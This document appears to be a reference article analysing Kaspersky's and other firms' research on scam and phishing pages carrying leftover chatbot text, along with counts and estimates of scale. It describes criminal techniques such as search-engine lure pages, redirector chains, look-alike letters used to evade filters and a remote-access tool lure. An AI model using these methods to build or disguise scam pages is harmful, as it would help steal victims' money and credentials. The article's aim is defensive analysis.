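# Kaspersky's research on phishing pages written by large language models

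## How scam pages are mass-produced and why chatbot phrases end up on them

A phishing page is a web page that imitates a trusted organisation, such as a bank or a social network, to steal passwords, payment details or other secrets. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, criminals have had an easy way to write the text on such pages. They can use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text or code on request. Some of them publish the output without reading it, so scam pages have gone online with sentences meant for the criminal using the model, such as an apology, a refusal or the date the model's training data ends. In October 2024, Vladislav Tushkanov of the cybersecurity company Kaspersky collected examples in *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*, an article on the company's research site, Securelist. He calls these leftovers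 artifacts, a term that covers any trace in a page's text, tags or code that shows which tool made it.

### From search result to stolen wallet

Scam pages come in several kinds. A fake shop advertises famous brands at large discounts, takes the customer's payment details and sends counterfeits or nothing. A lure page attracts victims, often through a search engine, and passes them on to the phishing page without stealing anything itself.

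In *FreeDrain Unmasked*, published in May 2025, Hegel, Kinion and Madabushi of the security firms SentinelOne and Validin traced one such chain from end to end. They named the cryptocurrency-stealing operation behind it FreeDrain. Their investigation began a year earlier, when a stranger wrote to Validin after losing about 8 bitcoin, then worth around $500,000. The victim had clicked on a highly ranked search result while trying to check a wallet balance.

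When the researchers repeated the search, queries such as "Trezor wallet balance" (Trezor makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys) brought up lure pages on GitBook and Webflow, legitimate services where anyone can publish a page for free. Each page was mostly a screenshot of the real wallet site. Clicking the screenshot usually sent the visitor through one to five redirectors, intermediate web addresses that route each visitor, to a close copy of the wallet's site. The copy had a form for the seed phrase, the list of words that gives full control of a cryptocurrency wallet. Once a victim entered the phrase, the thieves' software emptied the wallet within minutes. According to *Sophisticated AI-generated Gitbook lures phishing the crypto industry* (2024), by Netcraft, the redirectors sent suspected security researchers to the genuine site instead. Netcraft is a company that finds scam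 sites and has them taken down.

### Why scammers need many different pages

People phrase the same question in many ways, and search engines rank pages separately for each phrasing. Hegel and colleagues ran 700 variants of such queries every day for four months. They attribute the lure pages' success partly to their format, since search engines tend to rank short question-and-answer text highly, especially on a web domain with a good reputation. The operators also planted links to their pages in the comment sections of neglected websites, which helps search engines find and rank the pages. One photo album page at a Korean university, with a single picture more than ten years old, had 26,000 comments, nearly all containing spam links.

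Google's spam policies prohibit both parts of this method. "Doorway abuse" means making many similar sites or pages to catch particular searches and funnel visitors elsewhere. "Scaled content abuse" means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whatever the tool, and the policy's examples include using generative AI and automatic synonym-swapping. Search engines recognise identical copies most easily, so an operator who wants a hundred pages in the results does better to vary the text on each one.

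Security software also gives scammers a reason to vary their text, because a filter can use a single rule to block every page that contains a phrase from a known scam. Changing the wording defeats the rule, and so does changing the spelling. FreeDrain's pages contained 46 versions of the word "Trezor" that looked alike to a reader but used different characters.

Many of the lure pages that Netcraft found did not link to a phishing page, and its researchers concluded that the operators were flooding the web with decoys to hide the working pages. Work by Hegel and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. They observed that lure pages often started out harmless and acquired their malicious link weeks or months later, probably to build up trust first. A redirector address that Netcraft published also appears on the FreeDrain list, so the two firms were at least looking at overlapping infrastructure,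 and some of the supposed decoys may not have received their malicious link yet.

### Before and after language models

The scheme is older than ChatGPT. In August 2022 the security company Netskope described phishing pages on Google Sites and Microsoft's Azure cloud that imitated the wallet MetaMask and the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase, Kraken and Gemini. The attackers planted links in blog comments and added a fake FAQ to improve the pages' search ranking, and one page came first in a search for "have MetaMask account". Hegel and colleagues regard this as the earliest public description of parts of FreeDrain.

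Much of the work was already automatic by then. Tushkanov points out that software could generate and register domain names, obtain certificates (the files that let a browser open an encrypted connection to a site) and put pages online through free hosting services. Criminals who could not build a phishing site could buy or rent a phishing kit, a ready-made package of files for setting one up.

Text was harder, though spammers had a tool for that too. *DSpin* (2014), a paper on detecting machine-varied articles, describes "spinning", in which software replaces words or phrases in an article to create versions with a similar meaning that get past checks for duplicates. This type of spinning software takes synonyms from a dictionary, and they may not fit the sentence. For example, "secure your wallet" might become "fasten your purse". Words with no dictionary entry also stay the same in every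 version, so a detector with a copy of the dictionary can ignore any text the software could replace and compare the rest.

An LLM writes each text from scratch, choosing each word partly at random from several likely candidates, so the same request can produce a different, readable article every time. Tushkanov writes that attackers can now fully automate the creation of dozens or even hundreds of pages with different content, of much higher quality than synonym-swapping produced. According to Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* (2024), believable text used to be among the hardest parts of setting up a scam site, and bad text was a useful warning sign. Operators no longer need to know the language they publish in, but Netcraft notes that this also makes them more likely to miss mistakes in the text.

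By 2026 criminals were using AI website builders, which make a whole website from a written description, instead of rented kits. Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* (2026) describes this shift, and the company still finds leftover prompt text on some of the resulting pages.

### A production line, reconstructed

The steps described here, from search phrase to finished page, are reconstructed from traces that researchers found on published pages, and the requests are invented.

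1. The operator draws up a list of search phrases. One line reads "KuCoin login" (KuCoin is a cryptocurrency exchange).
2. A script inserts the phrase into a stored request, say "Write a 600-word article about KuCoin login", and sends it to a model. Another stored request asks for a one-sentence description of the page for search engines.
3. The model returns a reply to each request. The script may count the words and ask again if the article is too short.
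4. The script copies the replies into a template with blanks for the title, the body and the meta tag, a line in the page's code that describes the page to search engines and that visitors do not see. The template already holds the screenshot and the link to the redirector.
5. The script publishes the page on a free hosting platform and goes on to the next phrase.

Chatbot phrases end up on the page when the model's reply is not the requested text. The model may treat "KuCoin login" as a request for a login link and refuse. If the script leaves out the keywords for the page description, the reply may be a request for them. A long article can hit the model's length limit and stop in mid-sentence, followed by an apology for the interruption, and a demand for more words can produce an apology for the earlier, shorter version. Tushkanov's article has an example of each. A script that does not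 check the replies inserts them as if they were the requested text, so a refusal goes into the body of the page and a request for keywords goes into the meta tag, where even a person who glanced over the finished page would miss it.

Kaspersky's researchers had run into this problem a year and a half earlier. For Securelist's *Can ChatGPT detect phishing links?* (2023), also by Tushkanov, they sent web addresses to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked whether each one was phishing. They requested the answers in JSON, a format that other programs can read, and collected about 6,000 verdicts over two nights. Fewer than 0.5% of the replies either could not be repaired automatically or contained stray prose, such as the statement that "as an AI language model" the system could not browse the website.

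The team caught these because a program that expects JSON fails when it gets a paragraph of English. A web page has no such safeguard because it is meant to display text. If a scammer's requests failed at a similar rate, a run of 1,000 pages would contain at most about five bad ones. The true rate must vary widely with the request and the model, but even a much higher rate might not bother the operator. On FreeDrain's lure pages, the text was largely for the search engine and sat underneath a clickable image that filled most of the screen, so a victim could click on the image without reading the text.

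It is less clear how much of the production is automated. Netcraft takes the uncorrected artifacts as a sign of high automation, but Hegel and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. Webflow records in each page's code when its owner last published it, and the times for the FreeDrain pages matched ordinary office hours in India's time zone, Monday to Friday with a break at midday. More than 99% of the changes to the group's pages on GitHub, another free host, carried the same time zone. The researchers concluded that people run the operation by hand. They also found the string "4o mini" in the text of some pages. This is probably the name of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini model, which someone could easily have copied along with a reply from a chat window.

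A chatbot refusal left on a scam page is good evidence that nobody checked the text before publication. It is much weaker evidence of full automation, because a person who pastes chatbot output without reading it leaves the same phrase.

### What Kaspersky wanted to know

Tushkanov opens the 2024 article with the idea of capability uplift, in which an LLM helps people with limited experience or resources perform at a much higher level. In security, the worry is that attacks will become cheaper and larger. The artifacts were useful because they let outsiders track attackers' use of LLMs, at least while the models and their users still made such mistakes.

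The article came from the Kaspersky AI Technology Research Center, where Tushkanov manages a research group. According to Kaspersky (2024), one of the Center's teams builds the company's models for detecting phishing and spam, and the Center also monitors malicious uses of AI. In the 2023 article, Tushkanov similarly describes "our team" as using machine learning to analyse websites and detect threats such as phishing.

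Measuring uplift requires a baseline of what the same people could do without the model. Netskope's 2022 report provides a rough baseline for lure pages. The attackers it describes reached the top of search results before ChatGPT existed, so an LLM would have let them produce more and better text with less work, but would not have given them a new ability. Netcraft says that flooding the web with decoys would be impossible without generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the long history of spun articles, although those were easier to detect. Enabling a beginner who could not otherwise have run a phishing site is different and potentially more serious, but a stray apology on a page doesn't show whether a beginner or a veteran put it there.

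Kaspersky also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells protection against phishing. When its consumer product blocked 93% of the phishing addresses in an outside test, Kaspersky (2025) quoted Tushkanov in the press release on the merits of machine learning, and the 2024 article ends by recommending "modern security solutions". Netcraft and SentinelOne sell security services as well. These commercial interests matter little for the quoted phrases, which anyone could have read on the live pages, but more for claims about the size of the problem. In its press text on the 2024 findings, as IT-Online carried it, Kaspersky states that criminals "are increasingly using" LLMs for large-scale phishing and scams. It bases this claim on "a sample of resources", but does not give the sample's size or explain how the team chose it.

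### Three kinds of evidence

Case reports like Tushkanov's describe particular pages closely, so they can show whether and how criminals use LLMs, but not what share of scam pages an LLM wrote or whether LLM use is increasing. Tushkanov recognised the pages by their mistakes, so such a collection misses scammers who delete the chatbot's apology.

Researchers count live pages to estimate how common LLM-written scams are. Netcraft tracked the number of fraudulent sites with signs of LLM-written text through the spring and summer of 2024. Such a count can show growth if the detection method stays the same, but it misses pages with no recognisable signs. One busy group can also change the total, as a maker of fake shops did that July.

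In *PhishGen*, a controlled experiment, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models imitate the websites of four well-known brands, then ran the code to see whether it captured and stored a password. They deliberately left out hosting, domain registration and takedown evasion, so their results apply to making a phishing page, not to whether it would reach a victim.

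## The pages Kaspersky reported and what each trace shows

Tushkanov quotes or describes 19 pages in Securelist's 2024 article. Eighteen imitate cryptocurrency or investment services, and one advertises adult content. The traces on them range from nearly conclusive evidence that a language model wrote the text, such as a sentence that begins "As an AI language model", to weak evidence, such as frequent use of the word "delve".

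### Refusals and apologies

The clearest traces are refusals in the first person. A fake page for the exchange Crypto.com, hosted on GitBook, contained "as an AI language model, I cannot provide specific articles on demand", followed by made-up instructions for using the platform. As Tushkanov points out, writing articles is a basic use of LLMs, so the wording of the request probably triggered the refusal.

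Two pages aimed at KuCoin users had similar lines. The model wrote on one that it "can't provide direct login links to third-party platforms like KuCoin" and on the other that it could not log in to websites itself. Both sentences open with "As an AI developed by OpenAI", which also points to an OpenAI model.

The model did not object to fraud in any of these replies. A request for an article about logging in to KuCoin looks harmless, and the model could not see the page that the article was for. On the adult page, however, which used a supposed leak as bait and redirected visitors to dubious dating sites, the model cited "ethical guidelines" and declined to write about "leaked material" involving a particular person, whose name Kaspersky removed. The safeguard kept the model from writing the text, but the operator published the refusal instead, and the page still redirected visitors.

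### Replies meant for the operator

Some leftover text shows more about the operator's method than a refusal does. On a page imitating the STON.fi exchange, the meta tag contained the reply "I don't have enough information to generate a useful meta description". It also contained a request for the missing keywords and an offer to use them to write an "SEO-friendly" version, one tuned for search engines.

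A page on GitHub's free hosting imitated Polygon, a blockchain network, at an address containing the word "bolygon". One sentence breaks off after "Users can access a wide range" and is followed directly by an "Author's Note", which contains an apology that the response "got cut off" and mentions a character limit. The page's code also contained links to an online service, which Tushkanov does not name, that generates websites from text descriptions. The broken sentence and the note are strong evidence that an LLM wrote the text, and the links suggest that the service built the page around it.

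### The apology for a missed word count

A Webflow page aimed at MetaMask wallet users contained the line "I apologize for the previous response not meeting your word count requirement." The apology suggests that the published text was at least the model's second attempt.

Tushkanov considers two explanations. A person may have asked for an article, seen that it was short and asked for a longer one in the same chat. Or a script may have counted the words and automatically sent a new request, in which case short replies were probably a common problem. He thinks the script is more likely, because the apology was inside a tag in the page's code, and a person formatting the text would be unlikely to leave it there.

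That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a person would have formatted the text carefully. Webflow is a visual editor, so its users can fill in a page without writing tags, and someone who pasted a whole reply into a field would have pasted the apology too. Hegel and colleagues found signs that people working office hours were behind lure pages on the same host, and a worker with a word quota might well check an article's length without reading it. The apology is good evidence that the operator wanted a minimum length, but it doesn't show whether a person or a script enforced it.

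### What a stated cutoff can date

Models sometimes mention their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, in the middle of an article. Tushkanov gives three examples:

- A fake site for Rocket Pool, a service for staking (locking up cryptocurrency to earn rewards), described its information as current "up to my knowledge cutoff in September 2021".
- A page aimed at Coinbase users gave January 2022 as the model's last update. It also told visitors that Coinbase had no browser extension for its wallet.
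- A page from the same campaign as the Coinbase one, aimed at MetaMask users, gave January 2023.

Knowledge-cutoff notices are about as good a sign of LLM authorship as a refusal, since human copywriters do not have knowledge cutoffs. Tushkanov writes that the notices also make it possible to estimate how long a campaign lasted and when its operators created the content.

Cutoff notices are much less useful for dating a page. Suppose the Rocket Pool notice is correct and the model's data ended in September 2021. The text must have been generated after the model's release, which always comes after the cutoff, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out in discussing how to test forecasting fairly. ChatGPT came out fourteen months after the date in the notice, and Kaspersky published its article 23 months after that. If the text came from ChatGPT, the operator could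 have made the page at any time in those 23 months, and the notice doesn't narrow the range.

The release of newer models doesn't narrow down when the page was written either, because older models remain on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021. The company has recommended a cheaper and more capable replacement since July 2024, but it still offered the old model to developers in mid-2026. A scammer could have used the old model at that point to publish a page with the same notice as the Rocket Pool one.

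Models also get their own cutoffs wrong. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, told customers that GPT-4 Turbo had training data up to April 2023 but would generally give its cutoff as September 2021, as older OpenAI models did. In *Wrong cutoff date for GPT4 Turbo in East US2*, a customer, Susai (2024), reported the same answer from a later version with a documented cutoff of December 2023.

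Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) later measured this problem in *LLMLagBench* by putting 1,713 questions about news events to a range of models and looking for the date after which the answers became sharply worse. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B output September 2021 as its cutoff, but its answers did not become sharply worse until after September 2023, and OpenAI's declared cutoff was July 2024. xAI's Grok-4 output November 2023, but the test result matched xAI's own figure, which was a year later.

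Models' answers about whether they know particular events are also unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts after mid-2021, but still answered that it knew facts dated up to early 2023. GPT-5 understated its knowledge. It answered that it knew 38% of the facts, but got 76% right on the subset the researchers used to measure knowledge.

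A model may take the cutoff date it states from its system message, the instructions that a service places ahead of the user's chat, rather than from its training. In *What is the actual cutoff date for GPT-4?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user reported that ChatGPT 3.5's system message included the line "Knowledge cutoff: 2022-01-01". The thread also includes one ChatGPT-3.5 reply that mentions a last update in January 2022, and another that gives September 2021 and calls the January date an error. Tushkanov attributes the January 2022 notice on the Coinbase page to a "fresher model" than the one behind the Rocket Pool page, but the same model could have produced both.

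When these models' stated cutoffs were wrong, they were too early. The cutoff date in a scam page's notice is therefore still the earliest the page could have been made, though it may have been made much later. These dates can't show how long a campaign lasted. The dates on the Coinbase and MetaMask pages are a year apart, but an operator with access to two models could have made both pages on the same day.

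### Weaker signs in the wording

Tushkanov calls sentences of the form "While I can't…, I can certainly…" a fairly clear sign of an LLM. A page aimed at users of the exchange BitMart contained one, with a disclaimer about lacking "direct access to specific websites" followed by an offer of the general steps for logging in to "a typical online platform". A page for Gemini (the cryptocurrency exchange, not Google's model) had "a general overview" instead of specific instructions. Another, for the Exodus wallet, included a disclaimer about having no "specific details" of the wallet's login process.

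A human support agent could write any of these sentences. They are suspicious mainly because they appeared under a company's brand, and a company has no reason to say on its own login page that it doesn't know how its customers log in.

Words that language models favour are even weaker evidence that a model wrote a page. Two pages about Ledger, a maker of devices that store cryptocurrency keys, used "delve", and one of them also used "ever-evolving world". A page for the exchange Bitbuy had the heading "Navigating the Crypto Seas". Another page invited users of the investment platform iTrustCapital to "delve into the ever-changing precious metals market".

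Kaspersky has given two different assessments of words such as "delve" as signs of LLM use. In the article, Tushkanov calls them "pretty strong indicators", though no guarantee. The company's press release, which CXO Insight Middle East carried as *Kaspersky identifies key signs of AI usage in phishing attacks* (2024), describes them as signs that are not considered strong. The press release's assessment is more accurate, because plenty of honest marketing copy is written in this style, by people and by LLMs. Tushkanov also concludes that scammers can easily swap the words for others. "Delve" alone would have been weak evidence that an LLM wrote one of the Ledger pages, but he could be more confident because the page belonged to a campaign with stronger traces elsewhere.

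One of the KuCoin pages contains the phrase "delve into the intricates of KuCoin login", where the writer must have meant "intricacies". LLMs seldom make that kind of mistake, so unless Kaspersky mistyped the quotation, a person or a second program may have altered the model's text.

### Look-alike letters in the titles

Several pages had a different kind of trace in their titles, where unusual characters replaced ordinary letters. The Crypto.com page was titled "Crypto.coɱ Ĺogin". The ɱ is a phonetic symbol and the Ĺ is a letter used in Slovak, but a hurried reader sees an ordinary m and L. Another KuCoin page had "Loᘜin" in its title, where a character from a script for Indigenous languages of Canada replaced the g. A Coinbase page spelled its title in mathematical symbols, which the browser had trouble displaying.

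FreeDrain's operators disguised "Trezor" in the same way. Unicode assigns m and ɱ different numbers, so a filter won't match a disguised word unless it first converts look-alike characters to plain letters. The body of the KuCoin page still contained "KuCoin login" in plain letters, so a filter that checked the body as well as the title would have found the phrase.

Such letters are not evidence that an LLM wrote the text, because spammers can add them to text from any source, and a model asked for an article about Crypto.com would normally spell the name correctly. If anything, they suggest that someone edited the text afterward to disguise the words most likely to trigger a filter. The Crypto.com page has a disguised title, but the text below it still contains the phrase "as an AI language model".

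### Nineteen pages, an unknown number of operators

The 19 pages may come from only a few groups. Tushkanov attributes the Coinbase and MetaMask pages with cutoff notices to one campaign, and likewise links several of the pages containing "delve" to each other. He does not say how many campaigns there were, and it is also unknown how his team chose its sample. The large share of cryptocurrency pages could therefore reflect what scammers use LLMs for, one busy group's choice of targets, or where Kaspersky searched. Nearly all the operators were careless, but this sample can't show how typical that is.

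### From stray sentences to website builders

Kaspersky's later reports focus less on a page's text and more on the tool used to build the page. Its 2025 Securelist overview, *New trends in phishing and scams*, describes criminals using AI website builders that copy a real site's design and add a sign-in form. Some of the resulting pages are nearly indistinguishable from the original. Others are generic templates that collect whatever a visitor types, and often nobody checks them before they are used. Several had sign-in forms for brands that do not offer sign-in pages.

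A login form for a service that has no logins suggests the same carelessness as leaving an AI refusal message on a published page. It is weaker evidence of AI, though, because a lazy operator with an ordinary phishing kit could put a generic form under any brand's name. Kaspersky does not explain how it knew that AI builders had made these sites.

Kaspersky gives more detail about a campaign that it made public in November 2025. Its *Attacks using Syncro & AI-generated websites* describes fake sites that offered downloads supposedly from crypto wallets, antivirus programs and password managers, rather than asking for passwords. Some of the sites invented security problems to frighten visitors. A fake page for the password manager Dashlane, for example, warned of an "encryption-metadata exposure" that it said only a download could fix. Victims reached the sites through Google searches or emails.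 One email told holders of a cryptocurrency token that they could now claim its new version.

Every site delivered a copy of Syncro, a legitimate tool that lets IT staff control computers remotely. The copy contained the attackers' Syncro customer number, so it connected the victim's machine to their account as soon as it was installed. Kaspersky believes the attackers wanted the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. According to the press release carried by Ada Derana (2025), the campaign targeted Latin America, Asia-Pacific, Europe and Africa.

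Most of the sites had addresses made of an app's name followed by "desktop.com", close to what someone looking for the app would type. Their designs were not exact copies. Kaspersky shows two fake sites for the Lace wallet that differ from each other and from the real one, though all three look alike at a glance. The fake site for Liqwid, a cryptocurrency lending service that exists only as a web application, offered versions for Windows, macOS and Linux.

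Kaspersky traced the sites to the AI website builder Lovable through what it calls "a few tell-tale artifacts", but it never describes them, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The artifacts could be nearly conclusive, such as a link to Lovable's own servers in a page's code, or weaker, such as a familiar layout. Kaspersky may have withheld the details to avoid showing criminals what to delete. The evidence that one actor ran the sites is easier to judge because it rests on the shared Syncro build and the pattern of the addresses. Kaspersky also writes that the website builder let the attackers produce fakes "on an industrial scale", but it doesn't give a number of sites.

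### When the evidence is the address

In March 2026 Kaspersky reported phishing emails that linked to apps made with Bubble, a service for building web applications without writing code. Dedenok (2026), in *Bubble*, explains why attackers use these apps. Security filters tend to block emails that link directly to a phishing site, and they treat automatic redirects as suspicious. QR codes get around the filters, but some victims won't enter a work password on their own phone. An app on Bubble has an address ending in bubble.io, which makes it look like a long-established, legitimate site to a filter.

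The apps only sent visitors on to other pages, and Kaspersky (2026) calls them "disguised redirectors" in its press release. Dedenok describes their code as a jumble of JavaScript and isolated Shadow DOM structures (sections of a page that the browser keeps separate from the rest), hard even for an expert to follow. The code helped with the disguise, since automated analysis often classifies such a site as harmless and useful. The redirects ended at a copy of a Microsoft sign-in window, behind a check run by the web security company Cloudflare. Dedenok was amused that the copy still referred to Skype.

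Here the hosting address and the style of the code both point to Bubble, but neither shows that an LLM was involved. Bubble is a no-code service with a visual interface, and such a service can produce tangled code from menus and templates. Dedenok says the fake Microsoft page came not from Bubble but from the phishing kits and subscription services that criminals use. He thinks it highly likely that at least one such service now also offers the Bubble trick.

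The report on Tencent EdgeOne Pages, published on 10 June 2026, contains even less information about how the phishing pages were made. EdgeOne Pages is a platform for creating and hosting web applications, which Tencent promotes as a quick way to build them with AI. In 30 days, Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 8,000 phishing emails in English, Korean and Russian that used the platform. Typically, a supposed email support team warned that the recipient's login details would expire in 48 hours. The link led to a plain form for a name, an email address and a password.

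Kaspersky describes no mark of AI generation on these pages. The case for AI rests on what the platform can do, but the attackers could just as well have written a plain form themselves or copied one from a kit. Dedenok says in the release that the technique "significantly lowers the barrier to entry" because building such pages used to require at least basic web skills. That may be true for beginners in general, but the release gives no evidence that beginners ran this campaign. The figure of 8,000 counts emails, and many emails can link to one page.

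Securelist's *How legitimate cloud platforms enable phishers to bypass MFA* reports that Kaspersky blocked more than 390,000 phishing pages on cloud platforms and decentralised networks in the year to July 2026. GitHub Pages and Webflow, which hosted some of the pages in the 2024 article, are both among the ten most abused domains. Kaspersky counted the pages by where they were hosted and did not separate those written by hand from those written by a chatbot.

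## Counts of live pages and what they say about scale

Kaspersky has not published a count of LLM-written scam pages. Its figure of 390,000 covers phishing hosted on cloud platforms, regardless of how it was written. The unit is also unclear, because Securelist counts "phishing pages" while Kaspersky (2026) calls the same 390,000 "attacks" in its press release. The company also counted 224,984 different subdomains, an average of fewer than two pages each. Figures related to authorship come from other firms.

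### Netcraft's counts from 2024

For about a year, Netcraft tracked a single group that used generative AI to help make more than 17,000 phishing and lure sites imitating over 30 cryptocurrency brands. Many of the lures did not link to a phishing page, so the total overstates the number of working phishing and lure sites. It probably overstates the number of LLM-written pages too, because Netcraft says only that it found LLM text on "many" of the lures. After Netcraft began its takedowns, the group moved some traffic to cruder Webflow pages made of a screenshot with a link, and only some of these had AI text at the bottom.

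Netcraft's other count covers all fraudulent sites on which it recognised LLM text, including fake shops, unlicensed pharmacies and investment scams. Netcraft reports that the number of these sites rose 3.95-fold between March and August 2024 and 2.75-fold "in July alone", from 165 domains a day to 450. It says no change in its detection methods influenced the July figure.

Netcraft takes the figure of 450 from the week around 31 July, but the figure of 165 from the week around 1 January. "1 January" is probably a slip for 1 July, since Netcraft's sentence is about July. If January is correct, the rise took seven months, and growth averaged about 15% a month instead of 173% in one month.

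The count also fluctuated a lot. Netcraft's third figure is a 5.2-fold rise in the 30 days from 6 July, which is larger than the rise over the whole period from March to August. This is possible only if the count was lower in early July than in March, or if it had fallen from its peak by the end of the period. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

Netcraft attributes the July spike to one operator of fake shops, who used an LLM to rewrite product descriptions, but it puts that operator's share of the month's jump at 30%. If that share is right, the operator added about 86 of the 285 extra domains a day, and everyone else's sites still more than doubled, from 165 to about 364 a day.

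Copying can also inflate Netcraft's count. Netcraft found a fake investment firm, "Britannic Finance", whose text closely followed that of another, "Cleveland Invest", with some words replaced. The copier seems to have used an LLM for the rewriting. But a scammer who copies a page unchanged also copies its stray chatbot phrases, so the count would include the copy even if its operator had never used a model. The undercount is probably larger, because the count misses any operator who deletes the phrases. Netcraft describes its examples as the "clear-cut cases" and the tip of the iceberg.

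The link between LLMs and growth is weaker in a later article, Netcraft's *Black Friday Gets a Fakeover* (2024). The number of domains hosting fake stores rose 110% between August and October 2024, and Netcraft writes that LLM use was "powering the surge". That figure covers all fake stores, though, not only those with LLM-written text. Fake stores also multiply before Christmas without LLMs, since Netcraft recorded a 135% rise before the 2023 holidays and did not see LLM-written product descriptions in shops until July 2024.

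### How the FreeDrain researchers counted

Hegel and colleagues started from search results instead of stray phrases. For each of their 700 daily queries, a crawler read up to 40 pages of results on every search engine they used. After four months they had more than 200,000 different addresses on at least a dozen publishing platforms. They filtered out everything they could not tie to FreeDrain, which left over 38,000 subdomains with lure pages.

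The filtering was difficult because the same lure page could lead to a phishing page, the genuine wallet site, a dead address or nowhere, depending on when and how someone visited it. The wording and formatting varied too. The redirectors often stayed the same across pages and platforms, so the researchers grouped the pages by their links to known redirectors. They also revisited every suspected page on a schedule to catch harmless ones that later gained a malicious link.

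Unlike Netcraft's count of AI text, this method can find a lure page with flawless prose, but it doesn't measure LLM use. Hegel and colleagues write that the text on "many" lure pages bore clear signs of an LLM, such as the leftover string "4o mini", but they do not say how many of the 38,000 did. The operation has also been running since at least 2022, so some of the text may be older than ChatGPT.

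FreeDrain reportedly accelerated in mid-2024, which would fit a group that had just found a faster way to write. But the chart showing this uses the times when pages were "last published". Editing an old page gives it a new date, and pages that a host has already removed may be missing. Both effects make recent months look busier, so the real acceleration may have been smaller.

### Why the totals can't be added together

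Netcraft's 17,000 sites can't simply be added to FreeDrain's 38,000 subdomains, because some of them may be the same pages. Both firms list the same redirector, a .com domain named "shotheatsgnovel", and the rest of their descriptions also match closely. In both, lure pages on GitBook and Webflow lead through .com redirectors registered with the company Key-Systems to phishing pages on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The attackers in both also planted links in the comment sections of other people's websites.

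Different groups may use the same redirector. Hegel and colleagues traced FreeDrain's redirectors to a network of thousands of domains that route traffic for many purposes. They consider two explanations: FreeDrain rents the redirectors from a service that other criminals also use, or it is one division of a larger organisation. If it rents them, Netcraft may have tracked a different customer of the same service.

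The published addresses don't show how much the two firms' counts overlap. Netcraft printed three of the group's phishing addresses on Azure, and none of them is on the list of phishing addresses in the FreeDrain report. But these groups replace their addresses constantly, and the two reports came out many months apart. Comparing the full lists would show how many pages both firms counted, but neither firm has published its full list.

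Some or all of Kaspersky's 19 pages may belong to the same operation. They use hosts and brands that appear in both reports, and they disguise brand names with look-alike letters, as FreeDrain does. The FreeDrain list also contains the addresses "itrusttcepitalcoins" and "bietbutylogn", apparently misspellings of iTrustCapital and "Bitbuy login". Both brands are less famous than Coinbase or MetaMask, and both appear among Kaspersky's examples. But nothing on the list resembles KuCoin, which at least two of Kaspersky's pages imitated. Kaspersky doesn't link its pages to either operation, and any scammer can choose the same brands and free hosts. Still, the three companies' reports of LLM text on cryptocurrency lures may not be independent sightings.

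### Scripts or office workers

If the firms were looking at the same group, or at similar ones, they disagree about how it worked. Netcraft and Tushkanov infer automation from errors that no one caught, while Hegel and colleagues take FreeDrain's activity during office hours as a sign of manual work.

Besides the evidence from publishing times, Hegel and colleagues found that each GitHub account behind the lure pages had its own email address, and that the addresses fell into clusters with similar naming styles. This suggests that several people created the accounts by hand, perhaps from a shared template. Some of the phishing pages had a live chat window, and when the researchers used it, a person answered.

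The volume of pages doesn't rule out manual work either. If a team of ten operators had created all 38,000 subdomains in a year of 250 working days, they would have made 152 a day, or about 15 each. Someone with a template and ready-made text could make two an hour.

Both conclusions could be true, because they concern different stages of the work. The timestamps show when someone published a page, and the stray phrases show that nobody checked its text. An employee could have a script write a hundred articles in the morning and spend the rest of the day pasting them into Webflow. The gaps between publications would help show whether publishing was also automatic, since a person can't publish pages seconds apart, but Hegel and colleagues describe only the overall daily and weekly pattern.

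The fake shops provide much better evidence of automation. In four days in November 2024, Netcraft detected more than 9,000 new fake-store domains on SHOPYY, a Chinese platform for building online stores. The shops copied their products from Amazon and used an LLM to reword the listings. One site selling air conditioning equipment published a reworded version of the operator's own instructions as a product description, with the stray letters "MA" expanded to "Massachusetts". Netcraft attributes this to the model receiving too little product text. A person pasting in descriptions one at a time would probably have noticed the missing text, but a script would send the request anyway.

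### A rough share of all phishing

Netcraft's daily figure allows a rough estimate of how common recognisable LLM text was in mid-2024. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from its members and the public, publishes a quarterly total of phishing attacks. There were 932,923 in the third quarter, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2024* (2024). At 450 domains a day, Netcraft would have found 41,400 in the quarter's 92 days:

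450 × 92 ÷ 932,923 ≈ 4.4%

At the lower rate of 165 a day, the result is 1.6%.

Neither percentage is a true share, because the two organisations count different things. APWG counts unique phishing sites, identified from the addresses in reported emails. Netcraft's domains include fake shops and pharmacies, many of which wouldn't qualify as phishing sites, so the ratio is too high. Using 450, the average for one busy week, as the rate for a whole quarter also inflates it. But Netcraft counts only sites with recognisable traces, which makes the ratio too low as an estimate of all LLM use, possibly by a large factor.

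The share also depends on which total is used. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which draws on several feeds of reported phishing addresses, gives about 617,000 attacks for May to July 2024. With that total, 450 domains a day would be 6.7%.

APWG's total is also a poor guide to the kind of page Kaspersky collected. OpSec Security, an APWG member, found that only 2.4% of attacks that quarter targeted cryptocurrency services, which would be roughly 22,000 sites if the same share applied to APWG's total. FreeDrain alone had 38,000 lure subdomains in four months of search results. Victims find lure pages through search engines, so a count based on phishing emails will miss most of them. The ratio supports only the conclusion that sites with obvious chatbot leftovers were a small minority in the summer of 2024, probably a few percent.

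Total phishing has not grown in step with the counts of AI-written pages. APWG (2026) recorded 3.8 million attacks in 2025, against 3.76 million in 2024. It counted 892,494 attacks in the third quarter of 2025, about 4% fewer than in the same quarter a year earlier (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025*, 2025). Attacks rose in 2026, and June had the most of any month since April 2023, but the second-quarter total of 1,069,681 was still below the 1,130,393 of a year earlier (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

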